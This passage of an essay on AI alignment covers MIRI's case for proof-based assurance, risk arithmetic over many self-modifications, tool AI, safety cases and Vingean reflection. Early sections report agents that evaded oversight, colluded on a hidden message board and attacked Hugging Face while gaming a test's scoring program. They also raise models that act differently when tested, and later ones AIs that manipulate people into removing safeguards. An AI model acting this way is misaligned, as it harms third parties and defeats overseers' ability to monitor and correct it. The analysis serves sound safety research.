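A study from August 2026 is more encouraging about whether solutions carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models try to correct ten kinds of failure in other models. They chose failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them, checked the scores and tried again. They had to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less capable.

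The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, and on Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had experimented on. In a comparison on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, while 28 human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic says the methods did not damage the models' general abilities, while Chen and colleagues say the methods "largely" preserved them.

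Christiano had predicted this kind of result. AIs that are nowhere near able to take over the world can already speed up some alignment research, and at least some fixes still work when models get moderately larger. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result on a problem closer to the one that worries MIRI. Their agents also did better than human researchers, this time at finding ways to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are.

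But the agents in both studies could make progress because they had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people had already identified and could measure, while Yudkowsky worries most about failures nobody has foreseen. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an agent that improves test scores may partly be teaching the model to recognise tests. The unseen tests and simulated conversations make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model could recognise those as tests too. And a model 4.7 times larger is still broadly the same kind of model, and people can retrain it if they find that the method failed.

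A serious failure also occurred outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AIs that may be misaligned.

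*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying much too hard to do well in a test, and their main aim seems to have been to understand how its scoring program worked. The investigators found no sign that anything like conquest was the main motive.

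Marks's prediction again looks fairly good. A large number of AIs evaded their developer's oversight and cooperated on something they should not have done, at a stage when people could still stop them and read their messages. In terms of the earlier debate, this was a failed try that was not critical. It also shows that AIs can coordinate without any of them being superintelligent, and researchers can now study a real case of this.

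The attack is less reassuring about how quickly people notice. It took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI work out that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay did not matter much with these agents, but would matter a great deal with AIs that could use the time to copy themselves or make themselves harder to stop.

Developers can also survive a failure without understanding its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers would need to run all the models involved and see whether they repeat the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete records, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Ideally, they would train models with parts of the data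 removed to see which parts had caused the behaviour. Three people could not do all this in six days. If developers correct only the visible behaviour, they may, like the engineers in Bostrom's story, have fewer accidents every year while the underlying danger remains.

The investigators also depended on the agents having left tens of thousands of readable messages. More capable agents might communicate in ways people find harder to follow, or might not attack until they expected to win. One investigator later wrote that the incident was a major warning and might be the last one people get.

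## What assurance close to proof meant

The fifth step of MIRI's argument is that developers who cannot safely test a powerful AI need a rigorous account of why it will stay aligned as it changes itself. In its documents, MIRI mostly asks for something narrower than a mathematical proof that an AI is safe. Critics have often read this step as a plan to produce such a proof, and the wording of some early documents makes that misreading easy.

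### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

In September 2005, Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list what he meant by "provable", using computer chip design as his model. No known program could prove a processor design correct by itself, because the search would take longer than the universe has existed. But if engineers supply the intermediate claims, a program can check the whole proof. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could both supply the claims and check the proof when it rewrote its own code.

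He did not think this would give certainty, since the axioms behind the proof might contradict each other. He valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Informal reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, an argument of ten steps is right about 99% of the time, while one of ten thousand steps is right about once in 22,000 times.

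Yudkowsky was less careful in 2008. In one blog post he wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. In another, he imagined programmers who understood intelligence well enough to build a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. He called this "the only way I can see" to hit a small enough target.

These passages appear together in a note to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, originally wrote there that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". A reader sent him the passages a year later. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not about what it does in the physical world. He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the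 phrase because so many people misunderstood it.

For the grocery program, such a proof might show that every new version ranks possible orders by the same rule as the version before. That would be useful if the rule was good. But the same proof would also work for a program that orders only rice, and would show that it will keep ordering only rice however capable it becomes.

### The arithmetic of many changes

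In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. In the published transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky says that each self-modification could be a critical failure, unlike learning a new fact with the same algorithms.

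Suppose an AI makes n such changes, and each has an independent probability p of corrupting its goals. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

With a billion changes and a one-in-a-billion risk for each, pn is 1 and the chance of success is e^(−1), or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, pn has to fall to about 0.01, which means a risk per change of about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

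Testing cannot easily establish a risk that small. If the true failure rate is p, 3/p independent tests have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. So it takes roughly 3/p tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below p.

| Number of changes | Highest risk per change for a 99% chance of success | Tests without a failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
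| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The figures in the last column also hold only if the tests are a fair sample of the changes the AI will make. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that he trusted statistical guarantees for exactly what they state. If someone drew a thousand balls from a well-mixed barrel and found no bad ones, he would trust the next draw. But a superintelligence would be working in conditions that nobody could have sampled, so he did not think statistical testing could justify even 90% confidence in it.

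Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the 90% figure. He thought that someone who understood a system well enough to calculate a 90% chance of success could probably reach 99.99999% with a little more effort. When Steinhardt asked why he thought nobody could get a guarantee of that kind, Yudkowsky said he would happily take one, and that this was what having a Friendly AI would look like. So he accepted probabilities in principle, but doubted that anyone could get a trustworthy one by testing the parts of a system they did not understand.

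A proof helps because it changes how the risks combine. Let q be the probability that something is wrong with the whole method, such as a bad axiom or a fault in the program that checks proofs. The chance of success is then

(1 − q)·(1 − p)^n

If the AI accepts only changes that come with a checked proof, p may be close to zero, and the chance of success is about 1 − q no matter how many changes it makes. With a 10% doubt about the method, the chance of success is still about 90% after a billion changes. This explains how MIRI could ask for proofs while denying that they bring certainty. It wanted to replace a billion small risks with a few large ones that people could examine before switching the AI on.

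### Would the risks really add up?

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. An AI that checks its own changes would tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a billion changes fall into a thousand kinds, all changes of one kind are safe or unsafe together, and each kind has a one-in-a-billion chance of being unsafe. The total risk is then about one in a million, whereas a billion independent one-in-a-billion risks would give a total risk of about 63%. However, shared causes reduce the total risk to an acceptable level only if the shared mistake is unlikely. If one blind spot has a 10% chance of ruining the AI's goals, the total risk is at least 10% even if the AI changes itself only a few times.

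There may also be far fewer dangerous changes than a billion. Yudkowsky told the visitors that only some parts of an AI need such strict treatment. If one part searches for proofs and another checks them, it doesn't matter how the first part finds them, provided it isn't a hostile superintelligence capable of breaking out. When Amodei asked about a visual system that a company like Google might train statistically, Yudkowsky was mostly content to put one into a Friendly AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system did not make decisions. He worried most about the part that directs self-modification, where an error could change everything the AI did afterwards. Muehlhauser's post similarly suggests that people might need formal proofs only for a top layer that controls the rest.

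This division is hard to apply to today's AI. Developers train a large model as a whole, and the same network perceives, plans and acts, so it has no separate top layer to verify. However, the number of successors may be small. If an AI company goes through ten generations of models before its AIs surpass people, a risk of one in a thousand per generation is enough for a 99% chance of success. This requirement is less extreme than it would be with more successors, but it is still hard to show that it has been met, because each generation differs from the last in almost every detail and nobody can collect 3,000 comparable generations to test.

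Later versions could also repair earlier faults. If a billion changes each carry a one-in-a-billion risk, and the AI finds and corrects 99% of the faults in time, the chance of success rises from 37% to 99%. Repair is plausible for a fault that makes the AI slow or bad at arithmetic, because the AI would notice and want to fix it. But an AI whose goals have changed would use the new goals to decide whether anything needed repair, so the correction would have to come from people, a separate AI or an older version that still had some control.

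Around the same time, Steinhardt and Fallenstein debated online whether an AI would need proofs to change itself safely. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict themselves and each other fairly reliably without proving anything. Fallenstein responded with a thought experiment in which someone scans Steinhardt's brain and runs it on a computer, and the emulated Steinhardt tries to make himself superintelligent without losing his values. This would take billions of changes, most of them small. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to end up with very different values or to realise how much confidence each change required and refuse to make most of them. Fallenstein thought it could make most of the changes only with formally verified proofs. If the risks are independent, the arithmetic supports this, since a careful person who made one serious mistake in a million decisions would make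 about a thousand in a billion.

Steinhardt thought checking changes might be much easier than MIRI supposed, because the AI could choose changes that were easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every way of getting from one group to another. To be safe, the list would include some transitions that could not really happen. A program could then verify any claim about this simplified picture. The AI would have to reject some safe changes, but Steinhardt did not consider this a serious loss. He said researchers had used such methods very successfully on complicated software.

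Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof for each change. The difficulty came with a long chain of successors, because the first AI cannot analyse the millionth in detail. The millionth will be much smarter and will use designs that the first does not understand. The first AI therefore has to reason from a general principle, such as that each AI approves only safe successors. An AI that reasons by formal proof has trouble using this principle because of Löb's theorem, a result about what proof systems can prove about themselves.

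Another participant illustrated the dispute with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The makers then let the robot rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The participant asked whether the module would really reject a harmless change, such as a faster way to sort a list, and if not, at what point it would start to reject the changes needed for serious improvement.

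Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had not produced a realistic example of the problem. Fallenstein admitted to having only simplified models, because nobody could write down a real self-improving AI. They agreed that they differed mainly over whether reasoning more like a person's than a formal proof could be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein could imagine such reasoning but considered it unlikely, and doubted that AI researchers would come across it by accident. Neither had much evidence. Steinhardt's methods had worked on programs whose purpose the designers knew, but Fallenstein was worried about programs that would discover things their designers did not know.

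### What a proof can leave out

The statement that someone has proved a system safe can mean three different things. The first is that the program meets its specification, the formal description of what it is supposed to do. This is the only one of the three that mathematical proof ordinarily covers. The second is that the specification captures what people want, and the third is that the physical system will behave as the mathematical description assumes.

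Muehlhauser's post illustrates the gaps with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a very large number. People called this "provably secure", although nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. The proof was still correct, but its description of what an attacker can do was too narrow. Physical computers introduce further weaknesses, and attackers have sometimes worked out secrets by measuring the electricity a computer uses or the radiation it gives off.

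The proof itself can also be wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a new digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of one of its main security claims. Two years later another group showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof was found to contain an error. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on the reliability of proofs, argues that such mistakes limit how confident we can be in anything, since people regard proof as their most reliable kind of knowledge. Computer-checked proofs reduce this problem, but someone still has to trust the checker and decide what it should check.

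Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could build a provably friendly AI in the strongest sense. He expected the specification to be much harder than in cryptography, because it would involve a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. He summarized MIRI's position as being that an AI with a proof might work and that one without it "definitely won't work". The second claim is very strong, and the examples from cryptography don't support it, because they show that proofs can fail, not that an AI without one must fail. For that, MIRI needed the argument about accumulating risks, which assumes that the risks are independent and very numerous. It also had to show that no reasoning less formal than proof could make each risk small enough, which Steinhardt doubted.

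### Karnofsky's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky made the most influential criticism of this approach in 2012. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he supposes that MIRI has built a superintelligence and has a formal argument that its goals are friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument, and MIRI believes it is airtight. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at over 90% if MIRI then switched the AI on.

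He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai, who feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong, as still happened in cryptography after decades of work. Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger. The programmers might express their values correctly, but the values themselves might lead to catastrophe. Or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world, and the fault might show only after the AI had changed a great deal.

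One reader asked why proofs of friendliness should fail as often as proofs in cryptography, when proofs that an ordinary algorithm works seem to fail less. The answer was that people can test an ordinary algorithm and discard it if it is wrong, and that it is easier to define what the algorithm should do. Both would be harder for a friendly AI than for cryptography.

Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. A very intelligent AI could similarly present plans and leave people to decide what to do, which would restore some of the chance to notice mistakes.

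Yudkowsky answered that this only sounds simple in English, and that someone has to define mathematically what a good explanation to the user is. If the AI's goal is for users to predict the results correctly, it could succeed by giving a sick person a self-fulfilling prediction, such as that death is certain and treatment useless. If its goal is for users to like the result, it could succeed by misleading them. He thought that spotting such faults in a tool would take nearly the same skills as spotting them in an agent. He accepted that a tool that did not modify itself would avoid one part of the problem.

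Yudkowsky replied to the 90% figure that he had never expected proof to guarantee safety. He thought 90% would be too low if MIRI were merely relying on proofs, because most goals that sound good and can be proved stable would still lead an AI to kill everyone. He said that most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove, but asked how Karnofsky could know that this was beyond a hundred very able people. He argued that human values are complicated but finitely so, and that the design might include ways for the AI to detect its makers' errors.

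Yudkowsky's question is fair, since 90% was a guess. But his answer concedes the most important point here, which is that if an AI's goals are proven to stay the same, any mistake in them is permanent unless the design also lets people correct it. Some readers worried that an almost friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one, because it would care about people enough to keep them alive in a way they would hate. Stability can still be desirable, but its value depends on how well the goals are specified.

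*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, another criticism of the institute, argued that researchers should develop imperfect safeguards alongside the theory, because nobody could be sure which would matter. It suggested that someone who feels 99% certain that a cruder approach will fail should lower that figure to about 70%, because experience shows that people are overconfident. That leaves a 30% chance that the cruder approach works, which is too high to ignore.

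### Formal understanding in the 2014 agenda

In their 2014 agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein called for a "formal understanding" of why an AI will behave well. Developers would need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why this practical system should solve it. They wrote that the second part would have to wait until there were practical designs, so only the first was open to theoretical work at the time. They therefore did not promise a proof about any real AI.

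Their example of a missing first part is Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position. He concluded that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal player, which searches the tree of all possible moves and replies, and programmers then knew what their practical shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

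Soares and Fallenstein did not dismiss testing, but they wrote that even extensive tests are insufficient when the only reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere is a gut feeling. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. The example supports their point about tests, but it is just as much a problem for proofs, because a proof about the simulated circuit would also have missed the radio.

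The agenda also says that mistakes in early AI systems are "inevitable", and devotes a section to AIs that tolerate them. This would make little sense if the plan were to prove everything correct in advance. The agenda leaves out program verification, the established field of proving that software meets a specification, on the grounds that many others were already working on it. It also allows people to delegate some of the remaining safety work to early smarter-than-human systems, if they can trust the results.

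*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), an earlier version, says that where mistakes can kill people, "it is crucial that the theory come first". The later version says only that "certain theoretical insights" must come first. A reader of the earlier version could reasonably think that MIRI wanted a complete theory before anyone built anything. The later wording requires much less, but it doesn't specify which insights would be enough.

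### Does Yudkowsky's 2026 account fit the documents?

In a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky complains that people saw mathematics in MIRI's papers and assumed that MIRI was trying to prove AI safe. He says that MIRI never planned to get everything right from pure theory, or to build an AI out of the kind of mathematics in its papers. He writes that people can use mathematics for other purposes, but declines to explain them again.

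The documents largely support him. His 2005 comment says a proof system might be inconsistent, his reply to Karnofsky says proof does not guarantee safety, and Muehlhauser's post and the agenda agree. He also still distrusts statistical guarantees. The 2026 essay argues that they fail for space probes because conditions in space differ from those in the test chamber, the same point he made to Steinhardt with the barrel.

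But the footnote is incomplete and could give the impression that the mathematics was only ever an aid to clear thinking. In 2005 and 2008 Yudkowsky expected the AI itself to use proofs to check its changes to itself, and in 2008 he could see no other way to succeed. In the discussion with Steinhardt, Fallenstein still thought that a real self-improving AI would probably use something very much like formal proofs for most of its changes. By January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

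People at the time noticed the shift. One critic said that MIRI seemed to study only proof systems and never testing, containment or backup safeguards. Muehlhauser answered that logic was a convenient language for simplified models, and that testing required knowing more about the eventual AI than anyone did. The critic replied that this was a better reason than the original one, but was suspicious that MIRI had changed its reason and kept its research programme. The suspicion was only partly justified, because the desire to avoid a separate risk with every self-modification appears throughout the documents from 2005 onwards. But the critic was right that MIRI had become less confident that real AIs would use the proofs.

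### Later calls for assurance in advance

Others have asked for more than MIRI did. Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) called proof the best current technique for "guaranteeing system safety", the same year Muehlhauser warned against the impression that proof could guarantee safety. A decade later, *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that researchers had given up too easily on understanding neural networks. It proposed using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to extract what the network has learned and restate it in a form that people can reason about formally. It also called for building safety into the physical, digital and social systems that an AI might attack.

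The last idea requires proof that a lock or a computer network is secure, whereas MIRI wanted assurance about an AI's goals through a long series of successors. If the system is secure against every attacker, its owners need not know what the attacker wants. This avoids the difficult question of human values, but it requires a correct description of the system and everything that can affect it, and the cryptographic examples show how easily people leave something out.

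Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed combining proofs with scientific models of the world. He wrote it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In 2024 he and many co-authors called such proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and described three components. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

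These components correspond closely to the three claims that a proof of safety can conflate. The proposal distinguishes them clearly, which the word "provable" alone does not. But the verifier can't show that the other two components are right. For an AI that controls a power station, engineers may be able to write a good model and define an accident. For one that talks to millions of people, nobody has a model of how they will react or an agreed list of unacceptable effects. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks, while MIRI's argument is about an AI that can do almost anything. Dalrymple wanted researchers to start building the necessary world models immediately. In August 2026 ARIA moved the subject into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

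AI companies have more recently turned to safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include proofs but can also rely on tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can reach. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models.

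As in the 2014 agenda, developers would have to explain why their evidence justifies confidence, not just report good results, but they wouldn't need a formal understanding of how the model works. Before a training run there is no model to examine, so the argument has to rest on earlier, weaker models and on the precautions around the new one. How much assurance that provides depends on how far lessons from weaker systems carry over, and MIRI looked for something stronger than tests because of this same question.

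## Vingean reflection: trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

A self-improving AI would have to decide whether to create each successor before there was one to examine, as developers do before a training run. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a less capable general AI that went on to create a superintelligence, rather than design the superintelligence themselves. A lot would then depend on how well this first AI judged its successors.

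### Deep Blue and the Vingean principle

Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in every position could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff generalized this in 2013 as the Vingean principle, which says that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They named it after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves.

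Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win. According to Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, they believed this because they had written the program to search through possible moves and replies for moves that led to good positions for its own side. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become surer that it will win and less sure what it will play next.

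Knowing how Deep Blue searched justified its programmers' belief that it would play to win and play well, but not that it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its chief programmer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, admitted in The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* that in certain kinds of positions human grandmasters had an advantage his team did not yet know how to program away. Kasparov narrowly beat Deep Blue in 1996, then lost the 1997 rematch after IBM had, as he later recalled, doubled the machine's processing power. The programmers also had some evidence from past results, since an earlier machine of theirs had won computer chess championships.

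A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but the 1996 machine examined 50 to 100 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need about one and a half to three years to match one second of its work. The person would also be running the program by hand, which is different from knowing in advance what it will do. Similarly, an AI could simulate a proposed successor on a particular problem, but not in every situation the successor might meet.

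### Why expected utility leaves the problem out

The standard mathematical model of a rational agent is expected utility maximisation. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose the action is to run a successor S. The result depends on what S does in each situation s that it might meet, so

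EU(run S) = Σ P(s) · U(s, S(s))

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s, S(s) is what the successor does in it, U is the utility of the result, and the sum is over all situations. To calculate the sum, the agent has to work out S(s) for every situation. The textbook model allows this because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including the output of any program whose code it has read. No successor could out-think such an agent, so the model leaves out the case that worried MIRI. Fallenstein and Soares therefore argued in their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* that expected utility maximisation does not respect the Vingean principle, and that researchers should work with models that do.

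Some models avoid the question by assuming that an agent's future versions will behave well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, assumes that its future versions will go on maximising expected utility. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a different model, in which an agent's future versions are part of its environment, like anything else its actions affect. The agent then has to convince itself that they will behave well, even if it leaves its own code unchanged.

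An agent that put a guess into the formula, such as an 80% chance that the successor will choose well, would need a reason to use 80% and not 20%, and the formula doesn't provide one. Expected utility may still have a place in a theory of successors. Demski's *Understanding Trust* later sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their important properties through self-modification.

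### Choosing between two chess programs

An invented example shows the difference between the two ways of judging a successor. An agent that plays mediocre chess must hand its game over to program A or program B. It values a win at 1 and any other result at 0.

The agent could compare the programs by listing moves. Suppose the opponent has three equally likely replies, and each program then makes one final move. The agent works out that A's final move wins against two of the replies and B's against one, so the expected utilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and it picks A. But to get these figures, it had to find each program's answer to every reply and check whether that answer won. An agent that can do this doesn't need either program. The list also grows quickly. If the opponent has about 30 possible replies each turn, there are about 24 million sequences of replies after five turns and about 10⁵⁹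 after forty.

Alternatively, the agent could read how each program selects its moves. Program A includes a copy of the agent's own method of play and makes the move the agent would have made, unless it finds a forced win (a line of play that wins whatever the opponent does), in which case it follows that line to the end. Program B searches much further ahead, but its programmer reversed a sign in the scoring, so it picks the moves that are best for its opponent.

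The agent can now conclude that each move A makes is either one the agent would have made too or the start of a forced win that A has found. So A will do at least as well as the agent would have done, provided A's search contains no errors. B's greater skill only makes it more likely to lose. The agent can therefore choose A without knowing any of the moves that either program will make.

This second method tells the agent less, because it gives no estimate of how often A will win. It can also make the agent too cautious. If B's programmer had got the sign right, B would probably win more games than A. But B's scores would still be rough estimates of who is ahead, so the agent could not be certain that B would never do worse than the agent itself. An agent that accepted only guarantees would choose A and lose more games. Deep Blue's programmers accepted a well-founded belief without a guarantee,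 and MIRI's researchers had to decide whether to model that kind of belief or a guarantee.

### Claims that cover every action

The proof-based agents in the 2015 report approve a successor based on a guarantee, which is roughly that whatever action the successor takes, it will first have established that the action serves the goal. Yudkowsky expresses this as a rule that an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are logical phrases such as "for every" and "there is". In chess, the rule lets an agent say of its successor, "For every position, its move is either the one I would make or the start of a forced win", but not "It will move its knight".

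Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent of this kind, which resembles program A. It has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, and a suggester, which is an intelligent component that the agent does not fully trust. When the agent makes an observation o, the suggester may propose an action a, together with a formal proof that

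EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

A suggester gives the agent a proposed action and a proof that the action is expected to do at least as well as a default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. The default could be to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester can be far cleverer than the people who built the agent, because checking a proof requires much less ability than finding one.

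This design still uses expected utility, but the agent needs only a mathematical definition that it can use in proofs. Fallenstein and Soares do not assume that the agent ever calculates expected utility for a particular observation and action.

Suppose that one of the agent's possible actions is to replace itself with a successor of the same design. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can prove that for every future observation, the successor will either have a valid proof that its action is good enough or take its own default action. The agent can do this without predicting any particular action, even if the successor has a much better suggester. If the new default is at least as good as the old one, the agent still has to infer "this action is good enough" from "the successor has proved that this action is good enough" before it can conclude that the change is safe. Löb's theorem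 prevents it from doing this in general if the successor's proof system is equally strong.

### Why they used formal proof

Fallenstein and Soares called it "not a realistic assumption" that an agent reasons about its environment through formal logic, but gave two reasons for starting there. Although logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, it is a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code. They also expected a self-improving AI to use some form of logic whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of that code. People already do something similar with autopilot software, the 2014 agenda's example.

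Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real agents to rely on proofs alone, but they expected the difficulties they found to have counterparts in other kinds of reasoning. They had some evidence for this. Christiano and others had built a system that used probabilities to get around the problem with Löb's theorem, and it ran into a closely related paradox.

A model can also hide practical difficulties. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built part of the machinery in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They gave HOL4 a way to infer "this statement is true" from "this statement has a proof" for a model of its own logic, using an extra assumption about very large infinite sets. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that researchers who studied only the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties were. Fallenstein and Kumar did meet difficulties that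 the earlier theory had not made obvious, the most important of which came from polymorphism, a feature of the logic that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

In slides on the project, Kumar (2017) noted that an AI may have to rely on more powerful peers as well as its own successors. Yudkowsky thought the problem might also extend to an AI's own future thinking. For example, a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute cannot know what it will think, but it should expect those thoughts to be aimed at winning.

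### Code checks and goals

Soares and Fallenstein thought existing program verification methods could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, because the engineers can state in advance what it may and may not do. An AI general running an entire war would be much harder to verify. It would have to invent strategies its makers had not imagined, so they could not list the acceptable ones beforehand. The makers could still verify a rule about how it chooses, such as that it acts only on plans it has proved acceptable. Code verification is therefore part of Vingean reflection in the 2014 model. The further problem is whether the general's own conclusions deserve trust.

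Solving that problem also does not determine which goals to give an AI. A bad goal can survive any number of self-modifications, as with the grocery program that orders only rice. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips and builds only successors that share this goal.

He contrasts it with an AI that accepts any plan with a good enough expected result. This AI would approve a successor that thinks the same way, but it might also approve one that pursues the best possible result by any means, since that successor's results would be good enough too. If its makers had chosen modest aims as a safety measure, the AI could lose that safeguard the first time it modified itself. Demski mentions that an AI could also lose its safeguards by manipulating people into removing them.

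### Trust based on a track record

People hand over power to successors without proving anything about them. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an essay on such choices, uses the example of a retiring leader who has to pick the next head of an organisation. The leader cannot foresee the new head's decisions. In practice, such a leader would look at the candidates' records in earlier jobs and ask people who worked with them. Similarly, we trust courts and central banks after watching them for decades. The Vingean principle therefore shows only that the evidence for trusting a successor cannot be a list of its future actions, not that the evidence must be a proof.

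Track records work well for people partly because a new director, for example, is about as intelligent as the old one and has usually done similar work on a smaller scale. If the choice turns out badly, the board can dismiss the director, and the organisation will probably survive. In a slow takeoff, an AI company could reproduce some of these conditions by making each new system only a little more capable than the last, giving it limited responsibilities and watching it for a year before allowing it to help design the next.

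In a hard takeoff, this kind of trial slows development drastically. A year of observation doubles the time per generation if each successor takes a year to build, but makes each generation nearly nine thousand times slower if building takes an hour. In the second case, a project that skips the trial will be far ahead by the end of the first day. A record of past behavior is also less informative when the next system is much more capable than any before it, and people may be unable to remove that system if it turns out badly.

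A project could still insist on small steps and long trials, but this slower takeoff would protect the world only if its competitors did the same or were too far behind to matter. Otherwise, someone has to judge the successor from its design, which requires a design they can understand. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rules it used to choose its moves. Nobody can yet read comparable rules from a large neural network, so an AI choosing between two such networks today would have to rely mostly on their track records.

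## Tiling agents and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

Unlike an AI that has to choose between two neural networks, the agents in MIRI's models can read a successor's rule for choosing actions and prove things about it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, October 2013) shows that even then, an agent can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does, at least by the most obvious method. The paper also describes some ways around this. *Tiling agents theory* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains the name by comparing agents that build very similar successors with repeating tiles on a plane.

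### A parent, a child and two registers

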